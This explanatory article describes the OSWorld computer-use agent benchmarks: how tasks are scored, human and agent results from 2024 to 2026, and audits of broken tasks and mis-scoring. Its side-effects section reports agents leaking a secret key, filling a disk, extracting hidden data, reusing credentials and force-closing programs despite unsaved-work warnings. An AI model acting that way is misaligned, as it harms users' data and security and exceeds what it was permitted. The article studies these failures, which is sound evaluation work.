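# OSWorld: a benchmark for AI agents that operate real computers

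## What OSWorld tests and how it scores an agent

OSWorld is a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released it in April 2024 with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Salesforce Research and the University of Waterloo. Its 369 tasks are ordinary office and home computer work, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation or entering a folder of receipts into a bookkeeping sheet. For each task, the agent gets a written instruction and control of a running computer. When the agent stops, a program inspects the machine and gives a score.

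A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by looking at the screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or code actions. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model that prompts it, gives it tools and carries out its actions. An OSWorld score measures the performance of the model and scaffold together.

There are three versions of OSWorld. The original is the task set that XLANG Lab released in April 2024. OSWorld-Verified is the same task set after a repair in July 2025, which the lab announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The lab has edited it further since. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate benchmark of 108 much longer tasks, which Yuan, Lu and colleagues introduced in *OSWorld2.0* (2026).

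### Why the lab built a new benchmark

In *OSWORLD*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made two criticisms of the benchmarks of the time. Some, such as Mind2Web with its 2,350 web tasks, consisted of recorded demonstrations. Each recording contains one route to the goal, and the evaluator compares the agent's next step with the recorded one. If the person opened a menu and the agent uses a keyboard shortcut, the agent loses the point, even though both would have worked. The agent also can't explore, because a recording doesn't respond to a wrong click.

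Other benchmarks let the agent act in a live environment, but only a narrow one, such as a few websites, a coding environment or a phone simulator. WebArena, the best-known web example, had 812 tasks. Its agents could click, type and use some browser commands, but they couldn't perform other common actions, such as right-clicking or holding the control key to select several items. Xie and colleagues argued that restricting actions in this way limits what an agent can learn. These narrow environments also ruled out work that moves from one program to another, such as from an email attachment to a spreadsheet.

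Their answer was to hand over a whole operating system with raw mouse and keyboard control, and to judge the outcome with a checking script: a program that inspects files, settings or application state after the task and gives the score. This moves the difficulty from the agent's side to the evaluator's, since somebody has to write code that recognises success in each kind of task. The authors wrote 134 checking functions and set this against WebArena's five. (MiniWoB++, an older collection of 125 miniature web tasks, already had 125, so the number alone is less of a novelty than they suggest. The range of software behind it is new.)

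### One run, step by step

Every task starts from a configuration file that contains the instruction, the commands that prepare the computer, and the details of the final check. The NeurIPS 2024 version of *OSWORLD*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, includes a sample file whose instruction asks the agent to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. The set-up commands download the spreadsheet and the receipt images, then open the spreadsheet. The section for the final check specifies the location of the finished file, the online location of a correct reference copy, and the function that compares the two tables.

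The computer is a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Before the task begins, the environment restores a snapshot, or saved state, of the whole machine, erasing any changes the last agent made. The simulation also makes it hard for an agent to do lasting damage to the real computer it runs on.

The set-up commands then put the computer in the middle of a task. People usually want help when they already have a document open or after a crash, rather than when they first switch the computer on, and Xie and colleagues tried to reproduce such moments. Saving a separate snapshot for each task would have taken gigabytes per task, so they relied mostly on small commands that run after the restart, such as downloading a file, opening it and turning to page five. OSWorld's guide to its task files now lists the per-task snapshot as obsolete.

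The agent next receives an observation, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The screenshot shows the full desktop, by default at 1920 by 1080 pixels and with the mouse pointer included. The accessibility tree is a text list of the elements on screen, with their names and positions, which operating systems produce for assistive software such as screen readers. Because the tree includes coordinates, it leaves the agent with much less grounding to do, which means turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right place on the screen. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so the authors had to reduce it to each element's type, name, text, position and size. Even then, they needed room for about 6,000 tokens to fit nine observations in ten. According to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, fetching the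 tree takes about ten seconds on average and several minutes for some programs, and the maintainers expect to phase it out.

The agent replies with an action, normally one or more lines of Python using pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. The command `click(300, 540, button='right')` right-clicks at a point on the screen, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. Because actions are written in code, the agent can use a loop to repeat a keystroke fifty times in one action. The environment also offers a closed list of 13 action types with fixed parameters for researchers who want to train agents by trial and error.

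The agent also has three special actions with no keyboard equivalent. It uses WAIT to let time pass, for example while a program loads, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare that the task cannot be done. FAIL is the correct response to an infeasible task, which asks for something the software does not offer.

After each action, the environment pauses, takes a new observation and sends it to the agent. The maintainers call the length of this pause critical because if the screenshot is taken too soon, the agent sees the screen as it was before its click and may click again. The loop runs until the agent issues DONE or FAIL or reaches its step limit, the maximum number of actions per task. Xie and colleagues set this limit at 15 in their experiments.

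The environment checks the outcome last. If the check requires it, the environment first saves an open file or brings a window to the front. A function called a getter then extracts the relevant evidence from the machine, and often a second getter fetches the reference answer. A metric function compares the two and returns a score from 0 to 1. If a task has several conditions that must all hold, failing one makes the score 0; if none fails, the score is the average. If any of several outcomes is acceptable, the highest score counts.

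OSWorld gives an infeasible task a score of 1 if the agent's last action was FAIL and 0 otherwise. On every other task, ending with FAIL scores 0. The success rate that people quote is the average score over all tasks. Thirty of the 369 tasks are infeasible, so an agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would get a success rate of about 8 per cent.

### The formal definition

Xie and colleagues write all this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of someone who acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. It has five parts, (S, O, A, T, R):

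- S is the set of states, meaning every condition the computer could be in, including files and settings that no window shows.
- O is the set of observations: the instruction, plus a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both.
- A is the set of actions, from mouse movements to DONE.
- T is the transition function, S × A → S. Given the current state and an action, it yields the next state.
- R is the reward function, S × A → [0, 1]. Given a state and an action, it yields a number between 0 and 1.

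At step t, the agent receives observation o_t and issues action a_t. The computer then moves to state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives a new observation o_{t+1}. The agent is rewarded only at the final step. The reward is 1 if the computer has reached the state the task requires or the agent has correctly issued FAIL, a fraction if the computer has got partway to that state, and 0 otherwise.

The conference version adds a set of goals G, here the instructions, and makes the reward depend on them: S × A × G → [0, 1]. This is better because the same final desktop can be a success under one instruction and a failure under another. The definition also adds symbols for the starting state, how states produce observations, and the discounting of later rewards, but runs are scored the same way.

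### A worked example: Amazon's cookies

In one task, the user wants to remove any cookies that Amazon may have saved on the computer. Cookies are small records that a website leaves in the browser, for instance to keep a visitor logged in. Xie and colleagues print a simplified version of the checking script. It extracts the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine, then uses a function called `is_cookie_deleted` to compare the data with a rule consisting of one web domain, ".amazon.com". If no cookie from that domain remains, the score is 1.

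The score does not depend on how the agent removes the cookies. It may use Chrome's settings, or find the cookie file and edit it from a terminal (a window for typed commands). Recorded demonstrations did not allow this freedom. But the rule checks only Amazon's cookies, so under the simplified script, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, and so logged the user out of every other site, would also score 1.

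The authors acknowledged this weakness, writing that their scripts assess only whether the task is complete and "pay little attention to potential unnecessary damaging actions of agents". They had looked for an efficient way to detect side effects but had not found one, because an agent could disturb so many things on a whole computer. A success on OSWorld is therefore evidence that the requested change took place, but only weak evidence that the agent left everything else alone.

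For spreadsheets, documents and slides, the script usually compares the saved file with a reference copy or checks a particular property, such as the page style. For the email program Thunderbird, it reads the profile folder, and the authors used a decryption tool to access the stored account details. One Thunderbird task asks the agent to add the addresses of people who have not paid tuition to a draft message. Because the draft is still unsent, the script reads the accessibility tree of the open window. When the right answer changes from day to day, as a paper's citation count does, the script fetches the current value from the web during scoring.

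### The task set

Nine computer science students, all co-authors, spent more than three months and about 1,800 hours on the tasks. They took most of their ideas from official manuals, question-and-answer forums, how-to sites, and video tutorials, using views and votes to guide their choice. Tasks that span several applications were hard to find there, so the authors largely devised those themselves. They also adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks.

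| Software | Tasks | Infeasible | Adapted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system (terminal, files, settings) | 24 | 5 | 7 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | 19 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 0 | 30 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 | 26 |
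| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 369 | 30 | 84 |

The infeasible tasks come from real users' requests for features that the software had dropped or never had. They are concentrated in GIMP, where they make up ten of 26 tasks, so an agent's GIMP score depends heavily on how readily it reports that a task can't be done.

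Writing and testing the check took about two hours per task. Two authors who had not written the task then tried to complete it, and the team went through four rounds of corrections. They were looking partly for correct solutions that the script marked as failures (false negatives) and wrong or incomplete solutions that it marked as successes (false positives). Xie and colleagues said that more time would have removed more of both.

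All 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a free version of the Linux operating system. The environment also supports Windows and macOS, but the scored benchmark does not use them. Linux ran on only 3.1 per cent of desktop computers in 2023, against 69.5 per cent for Windows and 20.4 per cent for macOS, according to figures cited in the paper. OSWorld uses Ubuntu for legal and practical reasons. A public benchmark has to distribute a working copy of the operating system, which copyright makes difficult for Windows, and macOS may not lawfully run on other makers' hardware. Ubuntu and most of its applications are free to copy, and their open code makes it easier for a script to check a program's state. For comparison, OSWorld also provides Windows versions of 43 of the tasks, mostly for Microsoft Office, but users need a licence to run them, and they do not count towards the score.

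Most evaluations use only 361 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, according to a review by the research group Epoch AI. The other eight need a Google Drive account, and Google's security systems tend to block logins from an unfamiliar virtual machine, so the task fails before the agent has done anything. On the *OSWorld* project page, XLANG Lab allows teams to configure the eight by hand or leave them out. The lab's software calculates the success rate over the tasks a team attempted, so omitting the eight does not lower the score, whereas a team that includes them and cannot get them to start loses up to 2.2 percentage points. In its instructions for running the benchmark, the lab asks teams to state which set they used.

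## How people and agents performed in XLANG Lab's own trials

### People on the original tasks

Xie and colleagues had people attempt all 369 tasks as a standard of comparison. The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 267 tasks (72.36 per cent). The median task took 112 seconds, and some took 900 seconds or more. OSWorld was harder and slower for people than WebArena, where people working under the same conditions completed 88 per cent of a sample of 100 tasks, at a median of 35 seconds.

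The students' success rate varied little by type of software, from about 71 per cent on Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird to 75 per cent on operating system tasks. It varied far more with the length of the task. They completed 85 per cent of the tasks that took under a minute, 81 per cent of those that took one to three minutes, and 50 per cent of those that took longer. Some of that drop is probably due to how the tasks were grouped. The groups appear to be based on the same students' times, so a student who got lost in a menu would have failed the task and also pushed it into the slow group.

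Scores higher than the students' 72 per cent are possible. The lab's checks before release suggested that nearly all the tasks could be done. The students made careless mistakes in repetitive work such as copying and pasting, and flaws in the tasks or checking scripts probably lost them some points too. Agents have since scored above 80 per cent on the repaired task set.

The human score reflects capable newcomers rather than experts. The students were learning each program as they went, and someone who edits pictures in GIMP every week would presumably do better on the GIMP tasks. But computer science students probably cope better with an unfamiliar Linux desktop than most office workers would. The score apparently comes from a single try at each task, since the percentage for each group of software corresponds to a whole number of tasks, as it would if the lab had recorded one pass or fail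 per task.

### The agents of 2024

The lab then tested language models of the time, including GPT-4, its image-reading version GPT-4V, GPT-4o, several Gemini models, Claude 3 Opus and a few open models. The authors considered the limit of 15 steps enough for most tasks, and each agent could look back at its last three observations and actions. The lab tried four kinds of input:

- the accessibility tree alone;
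- the screenshot alone;
- both together;
- Set-of-Marks, a screenshot with a numbered box around each element, so that the agent can name a number instead of working out coordinates.

GPT-4 did best, scoring 12.24 per cent with only the accessibility tree and no screenshots. GPT-4V came close with both a screenshot and the tree (12.17 per cent) and with numbered boxes (11.77 per cent). From screenshots alone, the strongest agents managed only 5 to 6 per cent. GPT-4's lead without seeing the screen suggests that the tree's ready-made coordinates helped a great deal. The numbered boxes had helped in other image tasks, but for GPT-4V they didn't improve on the plain screenshot and tree. Xie and colleagues suspected that the boxes cluttered the image because a desktop has so many elements, such as the cells of a spreadsheet.

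An agent that always declared failure would score 8.1 per cent. Of the 26 combinations of model and input that the lab reported, 21 scored less than that, including every agent that worked from screenshots alone. The next table compares this baseline with the scores of the best agent and the students in each group of software.

| Software | Tasks | Always declaring failure | Best 2024 agent | Students |
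|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 20.8% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| LibreOffice | 117 | 1.7% | 8.6% | 71.8% |
| Chrome, VLC, Thunderbird | 78 | 9.0% | 25.6% | 70.5% |
| VS Code, GIMP | 49 | 30.6% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| Several applications | 101 | 1.0% | 7.6% | 73.3% |
| All | 369 | 8.1% | 12.2% | 72.4% |

GPT-4's best result in any group was 26.5 per cent, on VS Code and GIMP, but it would have scored higher there by giving up on every task immediately. Xie and colleagues noticed that Gemini Pro, working from screenshots, tended to declare failure without trying much, which earned it credit on infeasible tasks it had hardly examined. The LibreOffice and multi-application groups are the fairest test because only three of their 218 tasks are infeasible. The best agents scored under 9 per cent on these groups, while the students scored more than 70 per cent.

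### Misplaced clicks and moved windows

To find out what was going wrong, the authors sampled 550 failed attempts. More than 75 per cent involved misplaced clicks. The comments in an agent's code often described the right steps in detail, and then the click landed in the wrong spot. The agent might click again and again until it ran out of steps, or open something by accident and never get back. (The count shows how common bad clicks were among failures. It doesn't show that three quarters of these attempts would have succeeded with better aim.)

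Agents also lacked knowledge of the programs. When asked to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, one agent tried menus at random until its steps ran out. Another couldn't centre a document's title. Agents did better on tasks that a few typed commands could solve, such as monitoring the processor for 30 seconds, which people found hard. But their preference for commands could also cause trouble. When told to cut a clip from a video using GIMP, one agent used a command-line tool instead.

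In another test, the lab took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V with numbered boxes had done fairly well, with a success rate of 50.79 per cent. Before the agent started, the lab moved the windows, shrank them to the minimum size, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. The success rate fell by 60 to 80 per cent of its original value. The agent could sometimes switch between windows but failed to enlarge a small one and carry on. Part of the fall may be due to chance, since choosing tasks on which an agent has just done well tends to select its lucky runs. Even so, a drop of that size suggests these agents depended heavily on a tidy starting screen.

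XLANG Lab's evidence that results carry over to Windows is much weaker. GPT-4V scored 4.88 per cent on Ubuntu and 2.55 per cent on Windows, with a correlation of 0.7, and the lab concluded that findings transfer "with a high degree of reliability". But the Windows set has only 43 tasks, so those rates amount to about two successes on Ubuntu and one on Windows. A single task solved on both systems would be enough to produce that correlation.

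### OSWorld 2.0 and its hours-long tasks

By 2026, the leading agents had little room left to improve on the older tasks, and the lab wanted longer ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents often need hundreds of steps per task, compared with about 30 on the original. The lab hosts its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that pages stay the same between runs and a script can read their final state.

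One task asks the agent to claim travel expenses for a conference and a talk. The agent has to read a policy document for the right account codes, find receipts in an inbox, and check them against a bank account. One receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The claimant's employee number appears only in an old expense report. In one run described in the paper, the agent took 493 steps and submitted the claim, but it earned only 0.76 of the available score because it got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments.

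Other tasks change while the agent is working, for instance when a manager posts a new spending limit in the team chat. In a few tasks, the agent should notice that something is missing and ask the user for it. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which the environment applies to the final state of the machine. The partial score gives weighted credit for the checkpoints an agent passes. Binary completion is stricter and counts a task only if the agent passes all of them. Most checks are ordinary code, but a language model judges things such as whether an email suits its context. These judgments account for 11.5 per cent of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. The lab's chosen judge model agreed with human markers on 98.5 per cent of checkpoints in a validation test.

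The human times are estimates. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints. The estimates have some basis in experience, since the researchers say the annotators timed the tasks, and two people completed each task during quality checks. But a range as wide as 2 to 5 hours is imprecise. Yuan and colleagues compared these estimates with the times the lab recorded in 2024 when they called the new tasks 48 times longer than the old ones.

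The 2026 results also include no human success rate. In 2024, the students outscored the best agent by 60 percentage points on the same tasks. In 2026, the best agent can only be compared with a perfect score, and people might fall well short of that too. Someone with an independent 99 per cent chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints would complete only about three in four such tasks.

### Results in June 2026

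All the agents worked from screenshots, this time with up to 500 steps. Some could also issue several actions in one step. The table gives the best setting that Yuan and colleagues reported for each model at this limit, except Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which it gives the highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
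| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

GPT-5.5 completed about eight fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, at about a third of the cost. Their partial-credit scores were only five points apart, so much of Opus 4.8's advantage came from finishing tasks that both could partly complete. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with 150 steps as with 500.

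Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. In an analysis of four models that did not include Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 completed 24 per cent of tasks expected to take a person under 45 minutes, 17 per cent of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and 5 per cent of those between 137 and 163 minutes. No model completed any of the 17 longer tasks. The decline is clear, but the zero is weak evidence of a further drop, because an agent with a true success rate of 5 per cent would have about a 40 per cent chance of failing all 17.

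Short tasks weren't necessarily easy for agents. Only 11 per cent of the tasks that people should finish within half an hour were easy for the agents, measured by average partial score. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up without thinking about it, but an agent has to find the close button in a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks.

### From bad aim to lost information

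Yuan and colleagues attribute most failures to agents losing track of the task, rather than to trouble with basic control of the screen. Agents forgot details they had read hundreds of steps earlier, overlooked messages that arrived midway, and submitted work without checking it. In a visa task that required proof of $18,000, the certificate on file showed only $12,000. The right response was to ask the user for another certificate, but weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. Agents also struggled with specialist work. Working from an engineering drawing, one produced a 3D model of a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Across all models, noticing and repairing mistakes took up less than 7 per cent of activity.

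The two leading models in this analysis failed in different ways. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to preserve. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the program's interface and kept the file intact, but it missed an approval that arrived late.

The contrast with 2024 is real, but the authors overstate it when they write that these failures "are not about basic GUI control or coding". By their own labels, which GPT-5.5 produced and people checked, Opus 4.7 had trouble reading or using the screen in 46 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 20 per cent. The labels also flag a possible mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment recorded in about four runs in ten for both models, so some of the failures may come from the test rather than the agent.

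### Side effects

The original scripts mostly did not check for damage outside the task. For some of the new tasks, the lab added eight checks for side effects such as leaked passwords, damaged documents and weakened security settings. It reports these results separately from the completion score. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key stored in one of the files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

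XLANG Lab also checked all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for risky methods. In about 14 per cent, the agent extracted hidden data from a program or browser. In about a third, it got around the visible interface, for example by changing system settings, forcing programs to close or reusing login credentials. Opus 4.7 did the latter in 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in 27. Not all of these methods are plainly harmful. The original benchmark accepted editing Chrome's cookie file from a terminal as a solution, and whether a shortcut is a violation depends on what the user would have allowed. It is harder to defend repeatedly killing LibreOffice and ignoring its warnings about unsaved documents, as one agent did.

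### Scores since June

In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* page maintained by Snorkel AI, a data company and the lab's research partner. It had completed 44.3 per cent of tasks, more than double Opus 4.8's rate in June, with a partial score of 77.7 per cent. Muse Spark 1.3 followed at 39.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 27.3 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost.

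The size of the improvement is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues warn that corrections to tasks or websites can change scores, and that only results from the same release of the benchmark are comparable. Snorkel AI's table doesn't show the release for each row. It lists Opus 5 at maximum effort twice, at 44.33 and 31.43 per cent, with no explanation for the difference. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33 per cent, so that run may have left out some tasks. Even the lower score is well above any score from June.

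Sources also disagree about Claude Fable 5.1's score. According to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an account of a talk by project co-lead Mengqi Yuan, it completed more than 45 per cent of tasks, while AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), a third-party index, lists it at 41.7 per cent. The talk's host mentioned a note from Anthropic that Fable 5 and 5.1 had scored zero on certain tasks because the company's safeguards intervened. The leaderboard does not list GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, both of which Snorkel AI ranks on other benchmarks, so the best current agents may score higher.

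## What audits found wrong with the tasks and the scoring

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking its tasks before the 2024 release. Over the next 15 months, users still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people spent two months confirming and fixing them, and the lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

Many of the reports came from agent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. These reports probably cover more false negatives than false positives, because developers have much more reason to investigate tasks their agents were scored as failing than tasks they were scored as passing.

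### What the July 2025 repair fixed

Some tasks broke because websites changed. One relied on a file export from speedtest.net that the site later removed. The car-rental site Budget began to show CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep software out. Shortly before the lab announced its repair, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, often because the checking scripts looked for specific elements in a page's code.

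They estimated that this had lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. That looks like an upper limit, because the 13 affected tasks are 28% of the 46 Chrome tasks. UI-TARS could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13, and it failed more than half of the tasks in the full benchmark.

XLANG Lab responded by checking web addresses instead of page code in some tasks, and by replacing a heavily protected ticket site with a similar one. It also flagged tasks that were likely to break again. (OSWorld 2.0 largely avoids the problem by hosting its own websites.)

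Other faults arose while the computer was starting up. In one task, the user wants a screenshot pasted at the cursor. The set-up commands press the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If LibreOffice Writer was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent started. The environment now waits for a file to finish opening before it sends the next command.

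Some instructions were also ambiguous. "Fill all blank cells" could mean every empty cell or only those in a certain range. An agent told to switch off Bluetooth on a machine without working Bluetooth couldn't tell whether to report success or declare the task infeasible. For some tasks, the lab added details to the instruction, such as a file format or an exact measurement. For others, it kept the wording and accepted several answers.

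The scripts also rejected valid solutions. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs. The empty line between them can reasonably change or stay the same, but the script accepted only one version. The lab had labelled a request to customise VS Code's background as infeasible, but agents then found extensions that could do it. The scoring rules gave these agents 0 for completing the task and would have given them 1 for giving up.

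To fix such cases, the lab added more reference answers and made the scripts tolerate small differences in colour or formatting. It also changed a document check from all-or-nothing to partial credit, so the same finished document could score differently before and after the change.

The lab's announcement doesn't compare the same agent's results on the two versions, so the effect of the repair on scores is unknown. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which tests typed-command work, the AI company Z.ai reported that fixes to the task environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 per cent, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026).

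### Private variants and central verification

The lab also worried that groups were gradually ending up with different benchmarks under the same name. People who found a fault often corrected their own copy without telling anyone, and some edited tasks to get higher scores. Even openly documented versions differ. For example, the edition in the UK government's Inspect Evals collection supports only 246 of the 369 tasks.

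XLANG Lab therefore offered to run other groups' agents itself and publish the results on a separate verified leaderboard. Developers have to publish the agent's code and a report explaining how it works, but they can keep access to the model private. The lab had moved its infrastructure to Amazon's cloud, where it can run up to 50 virtual machines at once. An evaluation that used to take more than ten hours can now finish in minutes.

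Institutions that the lab trusts may instead send records of their own runs, so a verified score doesn't always mean that the lab ran the agent. The scheme is voluntary. Epoch AI found that even recent references usually use just "OSWorld" rather than the new name, so readers have to work out which version a score belongs to.

### Did the repair change the instructions?

XLANG Lab says its repair mainly changed checking scripts and edited instructions only when "absolutely necessary", but Epoch AI says the July 2025 release updated most instructions as well as most scripts. Epoch AI also says the lab has changed about another 10 per cent of instructions since.

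The groups may disagree partly because they counted different things. The lab also moved all the tasks' downloadable files from Google Drive to another host, which would have changed the configuration of a great many tasks without changing their instructions. In a shorter version of its review, Epoch AI wrote only that the update "changed most tasks", which would fit this explanation. But in the full review it refers specifically to instructions, so the conflict remains. Comparing the wording of each instruction before and after July 2025 would settle it.

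Whether a repair changes the instruction or the scoring script affects how to read any rise in scores. *Benchmarks as Software* points out that, in Terminal-Bench, editing the instruction to match the script gives the agent part of the solution, whereas making the script accept any correct solution leaves the task as hard as its author intended.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much agents can benefit from clearer instructions. They had GPT-5 rewrite OSWorld's instructions to state what the scoring scripts check. People then corrected rewrites that gave away the answer or made the task impossible. Each agent attempted the tasks three times with the original wording and three times with the new.

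| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% |

Clearer wording alone raised scores by 3 to 10 points. The lab's edits probably had a smaller effect, since it didn't try to write the scripts' requirements into every instruction. Still, a score that is a few points higher on OSWorld-Verified than on the original benchmark could come from the wording rather than a better agent.

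### Errors that remained after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks that most groups use. One author inspected every task and a second checked a random sample. Most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. Epoch AI concluded that about 10 per cent of tasks still had serious errors, which it considered normal for an AI benchmark.

In one task, the user wants to see cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The script also requires both times to be noon, which the user never mentioned, so an agent that finds the right cars for the right days can fail. In another task, a spreadsheet is open at 260 per cent zoom and the user wants to "zoom out a little bit". The script only checks that the zoom level has decreased, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10 per cent passes.

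Other errors were simpler. One reference answer gave an average-filled median price as 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In one task, the user asks about films on the "IMDB Top 30 list", which the reviewers could not identify. In another, the user describes an unwanted page that opens whenever Chrome starts and asks, "What should I do?" The scoring script checks whether the agent fixed the problem, although the user asked for advice.

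Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found similar errors in 2026. In one task, the user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the script accepts only a document with exactly three entries. Agents failed all three attempts at this task, then passed all three after the researchers changed "five" to "three". In another, the user wants to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", but the script checks a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as idle.

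About 10 per cent of tasks also depend on live websites, according to Epoch AI, so they may become harder or impossible even if no one edits them. One hotel search on TripAdvisor passes only if certain elements are at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would break it. These tasks may overlap with the 10 per cent that have serious errors, so the two figures can't be added.

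Epoch AI's error rate doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. The car-rental error lowers scores and the zoom error raises them, and the review doesn't include a count of each kind.

### Ambiguity and the human score

Many instructions are ambiguous rather than clearly wrong. In one task, the user asks the agent to align the first text box on slide 3 to the right, with different alignments on two other slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the text boxes are also grouped, so it isn't obvious which one is first. One Epoch AI author considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning.

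Epoch AI didn't count the ambiguous tasks, because whether a task is ambiguous is subjective. It suggested instead that ambiguity affects at most 28 per cent of the original tasks, since people passed the other 72 per cent.

The inference doesn't hold, because people can pass an ambiguous task by guessing correctly, as Epoch AI's second author would have done with the text boxes. Some of the 72 per cent of tasks that the students passed may therefore be ambiguous too. At most, the human score puts an upper limit on the share of tasks that the students failed because of ambiguity. The true share is probably lower, since Epoch AI assumes in a note that invalid tasks and a lack of motivation caused some of the failures. The human score also predates the repair, so it is weak evidence about instructions that the lab has since rewritten.

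The experiment with clarified instructions offers better evidence, although it doesn't give a count either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained much less than GPT-5, perhaps because it was already guessing the intended meaning more often, though the two also ran in different scaffolds. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how well its guesses match those of the people who wrote the scripts. When a user asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the script required the change to apply to all future documents. GPT-5 passed on the next try, after a simulated user explained the request.

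### Terminal shortcuts

Epoch AI estimates that about 15 per cent of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, rather than the clicking through windows and menus that people usually expect of a computer-use agent. Some of these tasks plainly call for a terminal, such as a request to force-quit a frozen program from the command line. Others, such as installing a VS Code extension from a file, can be done with either a single typed command or a few clicks.

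In a further 30 per cent of tasks, code can replace much of the clicking. One task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to learn which file is open, but a short Python script can do the rest. On the lab's leaderboard, agents with a tool for running code score considerably higher than those that work only through the graphical interface. Removing the tool doesn't always prevent agents from using code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python spreadsheet packages even though it hadn't been given a code tool.

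These figures describe what agents could do, since Epoch AI didn't measure how often they take such routes. A high score is still some evidence of skill with the interface, because an agent that passed every task in both groups would need to pass about 64 per cent of the remaining tasks to score 80 per cent overall. But a rise of a few points could come entirely from better coding.

### Correct work that scored zero

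In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, including 57 by three agents on OSWorld-Verified. Two language models judged each run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then independently judged every run on which the models disagreed, along with 30 on which they agreed.

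Of the 57 OSWorld failures, 47 were genuine, eight were successful runs wrongly scored as failures, and two came from broken tasks. The researchers describe only one impossible task, which asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery information, so those last two failures may have come from the same task.

In total, 17.5 per cent of the failure verdicts were wrong. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 10 to 29 per cent. Disagreement among the judges adds more uncertainty. On the 104 runs that people reviewed across all five benchmarks, one model found 7.7 per cent of the verdicts wrong and one human group found 20.2 per cent.

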